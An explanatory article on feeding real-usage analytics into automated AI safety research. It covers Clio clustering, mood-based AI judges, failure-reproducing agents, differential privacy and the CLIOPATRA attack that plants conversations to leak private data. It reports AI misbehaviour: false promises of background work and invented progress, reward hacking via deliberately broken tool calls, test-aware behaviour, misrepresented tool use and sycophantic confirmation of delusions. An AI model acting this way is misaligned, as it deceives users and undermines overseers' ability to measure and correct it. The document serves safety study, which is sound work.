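# Feeding real-usage insights into automated AI safety research

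## What is a safety research loop fed by real usage?

A safety research loop fed by real usage (a usage-fed loop) is a repeating cycle in which findings from people's conversations with an AI system determine what AI research agents work on, and the results of that work change the system. It combines two activities that developers have mostly pursued separately. The first is usage analytics, the analysis of many real conversations to report patterns and counts rather than individual conversations. For example, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool that groups conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, by topic. The second is research by AI systems, called research agents, that plan and run research steps themselves, such as forming hypotheses, writing code, training models and reading results.

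Usage data can be joined to automated research because the data show what goes wrong for people who are not testing the model, and agents might find the repairs faster than people can. Anthropic, writing about agents that each work on one alignment failure (a way in which a model departs from intended behaviour), identified researchers' time as the bottleneck, because someone has to propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the fix works on unfamiliar cases without damaging the model's general ability. Most of the parts of the cycle are public, but as of November 2026 no developer appears to have published an account of the whole cycle at work on the safety of a general-purpose model.

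### One failure, followed round the cycle

ChatGPT has sometimes answered a large request with a breakdown of the job and a delivery time. It could not meet that deadline in an ordinary chat because, as TechRadar reported, it works only while composing a reply, unless the user has switched to its agent mode. A user wrote in an OpenAI forum thread titled *Chat GPT lies* that they had submitted more than 100 pages for editing and received a schedule, but never got the promised update. PC Gamer's *I have been fooled* described someone who spent 16 days on an illustrated children's book and then asked Reddit how to download the 700 pages, which did not exist.

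Users report some failures in forum posts, but the posts don't show how common those failures are. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to find failures. These judges are models that read a conversation and label or score the behaviour in it. They searched past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then assessed whether the assistant had done something to cause it. In one conversation, the assistant promised to work in the background, and the user waited for hours and asked it to hurry before it admitted that it could not do the job. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Worsening mood is therefore a useful signal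 for finding breaches, although the ratio does not show how many there are.

The developer then groups similar findings from the judges. If many users have encountered the same problem, it is a failure pattern, meaning an unwanted behaviour that recurs across conversations and can be described in general terms. In this example, the pattern is "promises work after the reply ends, then invents progress".

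The judge in Sheahan's example identified the early promises as false because the model's later statements contradicted them, but this doesn't explain why the model makes such promises. The model may be copying how colleagues write to each other about deadlines, or training may have rewarded replies that sound accommodating. The model may also lack accurate information about its own tools, in which case adding a line to its standing instructions might help more than retraining.

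To choose between such explanations, a researcher needs to reproduce the failure on demand. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that reproduces a failure from a single bad example. The agent forms a hypothesis about what triggered the behaviour, then makes new hypotheses by changing at most two features of an old one. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 queries that should trigger the failure and 20 harmless counterparts that should not. *A3* does not test the agent on background promises, but the agent could vary the length of the document, add a deadline, or have the user come back after an hour to ask how things are going.

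The harmless counterparts matter more than usual here because some promises of later work are true. OpenAI's *Tasks* (2025) describes a ChatGPT feature that carries out an instruction at a set time and sends the result by notification or email. A model trained never to promise later work would misrepresent what ChatGPT can do.

The next step is to test for the failure. OpenAI says that when it identifies a failure mode, it often builds a fixed set of tasks with defined criteria and tracks the results across model generations. The step after that is repair, usually through post-training, which is training done after a model's initial training to shape its behavior. The agent built by Zhang and colleagues trains on a mixture of triggering queries, harmless queries and general post-training material. It aims for a failure rate under 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and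 as few needless refusals as possible.

Before release, the developer can replay the openings of real conversations with the repaired model and count how often the old behaviour returns. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this method deployment simulation. The last stage, which is the easiest to skip, is checking the forecast against live traffic after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this by rerunning a measuring procedure they had frozen beforehand. The behaviours they tracked included deceiving the user about tool use, which is similar to the background promise. However, their sample excluded conversations with file attachments, so it would have missed a user who uploads a long manuscript and waits for the edit.

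### Why some failures appear only in deployment

A tester has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. OpenAI notes that evaluation prompts also tend to come from contexts that have caused trouble before. This makes them a poor guide to the other ways people use a model.

Another obstacle is that some failures only become visible later. If an assistant promises "You'll have the draft by six" but can't deliver it, a judge that sees only that reply and doesn't know what the system can do has no reason to object. Sheahan gives a similar case in which a user asked ambiguously for an Excel macro, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows. Nobody could see that the assistant had guessed wrong until the user ran the code and lost the data. Simulated users could in principle supply these later turns, but they are hard to build well. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*,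 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who train a coding model at the software company Cursor, found it much easier to simulate the computer a model works on than the person directing it.

Models can also recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. If they behave better, as one would expect, test scores may hide a problem, but scores may also overstate one. OpenAI reports that models that reasoned a great deal about oversight respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests.

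Real usage alone is still not enough. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a sample of one million, and there are failures nobody should wait to observe. Researchers still need to try to provoke bad behaviour deliberately to find both kinds.

### Three degrees of coupling

In the loosest arrangement, people read usage reports and decide what to research. For example, an analyst sees a cluster of broken promises, decides that it matters, and asks a team to look into it. Sheahan suggests using her findings this way, to expose gaps in the Model Spec or in research coverage and to motivate focused safety work.

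In a more closely connected loop, agents query the usage data and propose research themselves. An agent might check whether false promises are more common in conversations involving long documents, compare the count with the previous model's, and propose an experiment for a person to approve. The agent takes over much of the analyst's job, because choosing the questions largely determines which failures people hear about. Privacy also becomes harder to protect, because an agent can ask far more questions than an analyst, and each answer reveals a little more about the users.

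In the closest coupling, agents also train and test the fixes. Zhang and colleagues have automated this work on small open models, and so has Anthropic with its automated alignment researchers, but neither uses usage analytics to find the failures. Zhang and colleagues start from an example that auditing tools have found, and Anthropic's agents work against benchmarks. An agent that trains models is part of a usage-fed loop only if the problem it works on comes from usage.

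Who approves a release is a separate question from how closely the two are coupled. A company could let agents do everything up to a finished candidate model and still require a person to approve its release.

### Account enforcement and direct training on conversations

Developers also read usage data to act against users who break the rules. Sheahan's judges flagged a conversation in which someone wanted help polishing a plea for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. If the user meant to deceive, she writes, OpenAI treats the matter as human misuse, which may lead to action against the account. Enforcement, unlike research on the model, requires knowing who the user was. The same software can serve both purposes. Anthropic uses Clio for both, and its Trust and Safety staff can go from a Clio cluster to the individual accounts behind it. Anthropic separates the two uses by restricting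 account review to staff with a legitimate enforcement need, and said in 2024 that it did not use Clio's outputs for automated enforcement.

Other projects train models directly on conversations. *WildFeedback* (2024) turned the feedback users give during a chat into preference data, examples that teach a model which of two answers people prefer. Cursor collects users' reactions to its Composer model, converts them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, and ships a new version as often as every five hours (Jackson and colleagues). In a comparison with live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also found ways around the reward. For example, Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail.

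In that design, the model learns to elicit favourable reactions from users, whereas in a usage-fed loop, a finding from usage determines the research question and the training examples may be entirely artificial. Sheahan says explicitly that mood only directs the search and is not a target for optimisation. The background promise suggests why this distinction might matter, since a confident promise pleases people at once and disappoints them hours later. Composer receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, which suits code, but a chat model rewarded on that schedule could learn to promise more.

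### Which parts are public

| Stage | Published example | Does it start from real usage? | Who does the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing and describing | Sheahan | Yes | AI judges |
| Explaining and reproducing | Zhang and colleagues | No, from an example found by auditing tools | Agent |
| Building a lasting test | OpenAI | Sometimes | Not stated |
| Repairing | Zhang and colleagues | No, from generated queries | Agent |
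| Checking before release | Williams and colleagues | Yes | Automated pipeline |
| Checking after release | Williams and colleagues | Yes | Automated pipeline |

The start and end of the cycle use real conversations, and the middle uses benchmarks and generated data. No developer appears to have described how these parts connect. Sheahan claims a "self-strengthening oversight loop" at the end of his post, but the post describes no repair, and so no retest of one. OpenAI's later post on its three ways of measuring alignment mentions tests of mitigations but doesn't describe agents that build mitigations from usage findings. Anthropic lists automated post-training of production-grade models among its plans. Developers may be doing work they don't publish.

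*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a full feedback loop outside safety, in a system that drafts tax returns for accountants. When an accountant corrects a field, the system records what it proposed, what the accountant changed, and what went into the filed return. Repeated corrections, once reviewed and grouped, become a test. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then traces the fault, edits the code, reruns the tests and submits the change to engineers, who decide whether to ship it. At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields right; within six weeks, 86% did. It is unclear how much of that gain came from Codex, since work on rental properties alone took about six weeks and substantial engineering oversight.

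This is the closest published work to a safety loop fed by real usage, but it differs in three ways. The agent changes the software around the model, not the model itself. It reads individual clients' documents, whereas usage analytics would supply only patterns. It can also check its answers against the filed return. There is no comparable reference for a broken promise, so a safety loop has to rely on an AI judge.

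Other systems do retrain a model. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a deployed model's logs, sorts the failures that a judge has marked, confirms each weakness with fresh probes, and trains the model on corrected examples. It accepts the new version only if at most two previously correct answers are now wrong. This is partly direct training on usage, since the corrected failures go into the training set. On seven test scenarios, the agent improved performance or held it steady, while naive retraining lowered it by up to 43 points. But the logs in those scenarios were synthetic, the two "production-style" trials used public benchmark tasks, and the models were small and did jobs such as sorting customer requests.

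Two further projects do not start from real usage. *EvalRx* (2026) starts from a fixed, labelled evaluation set. It diagnoses and repairs models under stricter rules of evidence, setting each test before seeing the result and adopting a repair only after held-out data confirm it. In *No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, agents used odd outputs and internal metrics to trace faults during a model's initial training. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) does start from logs, and it automates both their analysis and the auditing of its own results. However, its online triggers and release gate are not yet connected to production, and its fixes have not yet been tested in a real release.

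## How are private conversations turned into reports of patterns?

Users of AI assistants send millions of messages a day, far more than a team of people could read, and many contain things the users would not want a stranger to see. Anthropic built Clio to deal with both problems. Language models read the conversations, and staff who use the tool for research see only the name, description and size of each group of similar conversations. A research agent that works from such reports can only address failures that are still visible after the grouping.

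### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. An analyst with a narrower interest can first have a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics, and keep only those that pass.

Clio then extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the task the user wanted done, a model writes an answer of at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, locations and anything else that could identify someone. For a conversation like the one about the 100-page edit, the model might write "The task is to edit a long manuscript." In 2024 this model was Claude 3 Haiku, which was cheap enough to run on every conversation.

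An embedding model turns each of these summaries into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then groups them with k-means, a standard algorithm that picks k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they would help someone work out how much coordinated abuse they could carry out without it forming its own cluster.

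A larger model then names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, and writes a short name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its surroundings. Since a large run produces thousands of clusters, Clio also builds a hierarchy. It takes neighbouring clusters about 40 at a time, has Claude propose broader categories for them, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a parent, and renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. It repeats this until an analyst can start from a few dozen categories and work down.

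Clio filters clusters twice before the analyst sees them. It first drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so a cluster made up of one person asking about the same illness 200 times would be removed. A model then rates the text of each remaining cluster from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information. A score of 3, for details that could apply to a few thousand people, is acceptable.

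The choice of facet largely determines which failures can appear. If the facet is the user's task, clustering will put the broken promise about the manuscript among thousands of ordinary editing requests, under a name that probably doesn't mention promises. An analyst could find it by asking whether the assistant offered to work after its reply ended, but only if they already suspected that failure. A more open question, such as "What did the assistant do wrong?", doesn't require that suspicion, but it creates a different problem.

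### How far to trust a cluster

Anthropic checked Clio, the 2024 system, by hand and with artificial data. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate; most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests. They also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. For an end-to-end test, Anthropic generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Anthropic attributes part of that drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test data, and part to overlap between the categories.

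These are good results for sorting conversations by topic, but the test was easier than discovering topics from scratch because Anthropic supplied the correct top-level topics. Clio formed its own small clusters and then assigned them to those topics. When Clio also had to create the top-level topics, they were mostly sensible but sometimes too broad. For example, it put many questions about geopolitics in a group about explaining complex topics and fixing technology.

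After renaming the tool Anthropic Insights and opening it to outsiders in a pilot, Anthropic warned that judging the assistant's behaviour is a different task, which the published accuracy figures don't cover. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote their own questions for about 250,000 conversations each. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to catch the error, so the groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. But WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic.

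Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the open question about mistakes can make them look far more common than they are. If a facet asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will supply one, however small. The naming step adds to the exaggeration because its instructions slightly favor names that describe harm. A conversation in which the assistant agreed with a user may end up in a cluster about "uncritical sycophancy".

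To measure how often a behaviour occurs, Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories, including a "nothing notable" option when a question requires an answer for every conversation. The open-ended clusters can then show what each category contains. Cluster sizes are an unreliable measure of frequency because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics. If a cluster of broken promises doubled after a new model's release, a research agent would need a separate count before concluding that the model had become worse.

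### Safety uses and cost

A run is cheap. Anthropic estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, of which $45 went on extracting facets.

Anthropic's early safety work with Clio mostly concerned users who broke the rules. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation violated the usage policy, but the cluster revealed a coordinated network, which Anthropic banned. Staff also ran Clio after the October 2024 release of a Claude model that could operate a computer, because they could not anticipate every way it might fail or be misused.

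One application came closer to simply looking for faults. On a sample of 500,000 conversations, Anthropic compared a model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was with the flags from its safety classifiers, the filters that detect harmful content. The two mostly agreed when averaged by cluster (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers were often at fault. They had flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic reported these faults but gave no measurements of a fix.

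At least one account describes usage reports feeding into training. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes Anthropic on its efforts to make Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. The company took topics from its users' activity, hired people to write data on those topics, and generated more data artificially. It did not train on the conversations themselves. The account gives no measure of how well this worked, and people rather than research agents appear to have run the process.

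When Anthropic runs Clio for safety enforcement, it turns off two privacy filters, the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that employees get no access to raw conversations, but this applies only to the aggregate research, not to enforcement. A developer that built an automated research loop on usage data would have to decide whether its agents received reports with or without these filters.

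### Layered safeguards and differential privacy

To test the filters, Anthropic had an automated auditor score 5,000 conversations at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. The figure was about 1.5% after the first summaries, and the auditor found no private information in the final cluster descriptions.

The result depends on the auditor, which is a prompted model. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but Anthropic had made the bad examples by inserting fictional private details into clean cluster descriptions. The test is reasonable evidence of how well the auditor catches accidental leaks, but weaker evidence of how well it catches leaks that someone tries to disguise.

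Differential privacy takes another approach. It limits mathematically how much any one record can affect what an analyst sees, whatever the models do. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

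Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

When δ is 0 and ε is 0.04, including your conversation can multiply the probability of any given report by at most about 1.04, so a reader of the report learns almost nothing about whether it was included. That limit rises to about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 150 at ε = 5. A nonzero δ allows a further increase in probability, which designers keep tiny.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. If a system published a single count at ε = 0.04, the noise would typically shift it by about 25 in either direction. That hardly affects a count of 100,000 but makes a count of 25 useless. Each further release adds to the total ε, so repeated queries use up a privacy budget.

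Liu and colleagues, at Google, applied the idea to summaries of conversations in a system called Urania. Urania first finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For a sample of the conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five relevant keywords from a list prepared in advance (about 200 words in the main version). Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords alone. That model never receives the conversations, so a name or a malicious instruction in someone's chat cannot reach it. Clio has no equivalent guarantee, because its safeguards depend on models following instructions to omit private details.

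This protection makes the reports much coarser. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public chat dataset and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private imitation of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
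| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high one. Even the "high" setting gives a fairly weak formal privacy guarantee, with a total ε of about 5 once the budgets for cluster sizes and the keyword list are included. An AI judge that compared pairs of summaries preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, apparently because they were more concise. But when it scored them separately, private and non-private summaries both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

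A later Google study shows that much stronger privacy guarantees can still leave patterns to analyze. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people generated or edited images. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04, dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, and still had roughly 800 clusters to compare. This may be partly because they asked broad questions about many conversations, and noise of a given size distorts a large count less. They studied what people wanted from the image models rather than how the models failed, although one of their 21 yes-or-no features, whether the user discarded an image and started again with nearly the same prompt, comes close to measuring failure.

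Urania would probably struggle to report a new failure pattern. For example, if no keyword describes promises to do work later, the summaries cannot mention them, and the noise may remove a rare keyword. The privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, so someone who discusses the same illness in 30 conversations gets weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

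### An attack on layered safeguards

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) strengthened the case for formal guarantees by demonstrating an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker knows a few facts about a target and plants conversations in the data. The planted conversations draw the target's conversation into their cluster and cause the cluster's description to reveal what the target said.

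The targets were artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. When the attacker knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the targets, and its confident answers were almost always right. It succeeded less often as the run included more conversations, but it remained precise at 100,000. A language model used as an auditor failed to detect major leaks. *CanaryBench* (2026) also stress-tests cluster summaries for leaks.

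When Annamalai and colleagues reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it, questioned whether the attack was feasible in practice, and described mitigations it was exploring. It explained further in the Anthropic appendix that outsiders learn the sampling period only after a study ends, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the right time or the research question. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and get past human reviewers, who checked every cluster in the pilot. Anthropic considers the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

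Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the pilot's results. The team identified no users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description retained distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit does not rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic's analysis covers an outsider who plants conversations and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not the two working together.

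Random sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's defence. If a run includes one conversation in a thousand, the target's conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, however many conversations an attacker plants. This protection depends on studies being occasional and samples being small. A loop that analysed most of a developer's traffic every week would lose much of it, and if agents read the reports directly, the loop might lose the human reviewers too.

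### Whose conversations are missing

Anthropic's 2024 results covered Claude's free and Pro plans. They excluded the Team and Enterprise plans and all use of the API, through which companies build Claude into their own software. According to Anthropic, the 2026 pilot had the same gaps. Its sample from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic does run Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but only authorised staff can see those results.

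OpenAI's 2026 study of ChatGPT traffic excluded conversations with attachments, Temporary Chats (which don't appear in a user's history), and Enterprise, API and Codex traffic.

Privacy settings and contracts largely determine which conversations usage reports include. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found that by September 2025 the main providers used consumers' conversations for training unless people opted out, while enterprise customers had stronger protection. Permission to train on a conversation is separate from permission to count it in a report, but the Claude Code sample shows that the first can determine the second. As a result, usage reports mostly describe consumers. Businesses may give a model different instructions, connect it to their own databases and leave it running for hours, and a failure that arises only under those conditions may never appear in these reports.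 People may well choose temporary chats because the subject is sensitive, which would make failures in those conversations worth knowing about.

### What a minimum cluster size hides

Minimum cluster sizes hide rare failures even within the data a developer analyses. Anthropic does not publish its minimums, but if the minimum were 25 conversations, each from a different user and each with one response, a failure that occurs in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses would take about 71,000 responses on average to appear (25 ÷ 0.000352). A failure that occurs in 1.7 of every 100,000 would take about 1.47 million.

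Those figures are optimistic. A sample of that size will, by chance, fall short of 25 cases nearly half the time. The clustering may also divide the failure by subject, putting broken promises about novels and spreadsheets in separate clusters.

| Responses needed | 35.2 per 100,000 | 1.7 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| To expect 25 cases | 71,000 | 1.47 million |
| For a 95% chance of at least 25 cases | 96,000 | 2 million |
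| To expect 25 in each of five equal clusters | 355,000 | 7.4 million |

On the same assumptions, a run of 250,000 conversations, the size Anthropic used in its pilot, would contain about 88 cases of the more common failure and about four of the rarer one. The four cases would not form their own cluster. Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small to report, so these cases might be counted in a broader group, but that group's name probably wouldn't mention them.

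Larger samples help, and processing 1.47 million conversations would cost only about $720 at the 2024 price. But the required sample grows in proportion to the minimum. If a developer raised the minimum from 25 to 100 to protect users better, the rarer failure would need about 5.9 million responses. A classifier that looks for a known failure can count cases across all topics, which avoids the problem of divided clusters, although a privacy threshold may still suppress a small total. Anthropic says Clio is not useful for a single case of extreme misuse.

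## Can AI judges find failures nobody was looking for, and rank them?

Sheahan had OpenAI's judges track when users' moods worsened, to find failures nobody had thought to ask about. The theory is that people react, sometimes unconsciously, when an assistant fails them.

### Using mood as a search signal

The judges were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They read only conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. When a judge concluded that ChatGPT might have caused the change in mood, the judge explained the fault, quoted the evidence and described the apparent effect on the user. Models then clustered these diagnoses to find common themes.

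The judge has to consider why a user is upset, because the assistant may not be the cause. Someone writing about a bereavement may grow sadder even when the assistant behaves well.

In one conversation, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and described a weaker earthquake in a different place. When the user objected, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking the same question about whether to continue, when it could have taken the obvious next step. A judge that read those replies one at a time would probably have passed them all, because each question is harmless on its own.

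As a check on the method, Sheahan compared the failures the judges found in three models. GPT-5's failures were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve its tone, which was less colloquial. This fits users' complaints that GPT-5 seemed less warm. GPT-5 also made fewer untrue statements and dealt better with conversations that broke OpenAI's content policies. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, keeping a conversation flowing, honesty and correctness. These differences remained statistically significant after she corrected for the number of comparisons.

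The results match what users, and OpenAI in its release notes, had already said about the models. That is good evidence that the judges respond to real differences, but it doesn't show how well they find failures that nobody knows about. The finding about tone also concerns its share of all failures, which can change even if tone problems are just as common as before. Suppose a sample of GPT-4o conversations contained 60 untrue statements and 20 problems with tone, and a similar GPT-5 sample contained 20 of each. Tone would have risen from a quarter of the failures to half only because there were fewer untrue statements.

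OpenAI did not publish the share of conversations in which the user's mood worsened or the share that contained a violation of the Model Spec. Sheahan's post also omits how many of the patterns were new to OpenAI and how often people who checked the judges' diagnoses of live traffic agreed with them. OpenAI presumably has some of these figures, because it had to estimate how common violations were in conversations with and without worsening mood to calculate that they were "roughly twice as likely" in the first group.

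### How many violations does the signal reach?

A doubled risk sounds like a strong signal, but most violations could still be in conversations where the user's mood never worsened. Let p be the share of conversations in which mood worsens, and suppose violations are k times as common there as elsewhere. The share of all violating conversations that fall in that group is

kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p).

If mood worsens in 10% of conversations and k is 2, the judges would read 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%, of the violating conversations and skip the other 82%. The 10% is only an illustration, but the conclusion holds across a wide range of rates.

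| Conversations with worsening mood | Share of all violating conversations they contain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 33% | 50% |

Mood is still useful for finding examples. With p at 10%, a judge that reads only conversations with worsening mood will find about 1.8 times as many violations as one that reads the same number at random. But a developer that wants to know how common violations are, or which kinds are most common, also needs judges to read a random sample.

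There are several reasons to think that mood misses different kinds of violations from the ones it finds, which would make the random sample more important.

The most basic problem with tracking a user's mood is that it can't worsen from one message to the next if the user sends only one. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. In 63% of them, the user wrote a single message. The model found some kind of failure in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was plainly visible in what the user wrote in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed. Among conversations with several turns, users still gave no overt sign of half of the failures.

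Sheahan's judges would not necessarily miss 79% of violations, because they also look for subtle changes of tone and so would catch some failures that Potts and Sudhof call invisible. Potts and Sudhof also define failure much more broadly, to include answers that merely miss what the user wanted, and the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when models made more mistakes.

Potts and Sudhof checked whether the problem was out of date by having newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The fall is encouraging, but the design almost guaranteed that failures would be invisible, because no user saw the new answers or could complain about them.

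Their breakdown by subject suggests that a search based on users' reactions would find many failures in code but much less false information. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is broken and tend to say so. In creative writing, the typical failure was a plausible response to a slightly different request from the one the user had in mind. In factual subjects, it was often a confident wrong answer that the user accepted. Users can't see some failures at all, such as what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool and behaves as if it had searched the web.

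### Failures that users enjoy

Some failures improve the user's mood. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. For example, some users believed that relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude confirmed this with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users then returned with claims of larger conspiracies.

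A judge looking for worsening mood might miss much of this harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. User approval is therefore a risky training target and a poor way to detect the harm. Some users later regretted what they had done, usually after sending a message that Claude had written for them. But most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended.

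These figures describe potential harm in single conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not follow a user from one conversation to the next, so they would not have seen whether someone later came to their senses or got worse.

People outside the conversation can't react to it. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT gave a user step-by-step advice on making a girl cry, and the judges noticed because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. ChatGPT had broken the Model Spec rule against negativity towards individuals, which exists to protect the girl, but the judges might have missed a more cheerful user with the same plan. Sheahan calls the discovery of the possible gift-card scam "a fortunate catch" for a similar reason, since the judges had picked up the distress in the user's pleas for money.

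Mood can also produce false alarms. *WildReward* (2026), which extracts training signals from WildChat, warns that users often react badly when a model rightly refuses a sensitive request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, observed users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. But refusals made up less than 3% of the responses in every group they examined, and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. Refusals therefore probably cause few false alarms overall, though they could matter a lot in a search restricted to sensitive subjects.

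Recognising the reaction in the first place is harder. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, caught only 36% of the messages they had labelled as feedback on the previous answer. It caught 69% on short extracts that all ended in feedback. In long conversations, more than half of the later user messages were feedback, such as a rephrased request or a correction, so a judge has to distinguish a user who is losing patience from one who is refining an essay.

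### How accurate are the judges?

Sheahan tested stronger models as judges on examples from production traffic and from people who had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. Human experts had labelled how serious each problem was. Each judge scored the severity of every problem it found from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). GPT-5's scores were closer to the experts' than those of OpenAI's earlier model o3, and o3's were closer than those of the older o1. Letting a judge think for longer also helped, but less.

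The more capable judges also had higher F1 scores. F1 is high only when both precision (the share of a judge's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real problems it flags) are high. Most of the improvement came from recall, so the better judges were mainly finding problems that the weaker ones had missed. Sheahan concludes that even o1, about a year old at the time, was not capable enough for this kind of audit.

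The test set contained a higher share of problems than ordinary traffic does, which makes precision look better than it would be in use. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If half of the conversations contain violations, about 95% of its flags will be correct. If only one in a hundred does, about 15% will be correct, because most flags will come from the much larger number of harmless conversations. Filtering by mood first would raise the 15% only to about 25%.

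Sheahan expects detection to keep improving as models do. This is plausible, but the models under examination will improve as well. Potts and Sudhof point out that their own labels may be reliable partly because their judges were much more capable than the models in WildChat, and that a developer monitoring its newest model would not have this advantage. Sheahan's evaluation is somewhat reassuring because it included answers from GPT-5 as well as GPT-4o, but the post doesn't report the judges' results for each model separately.

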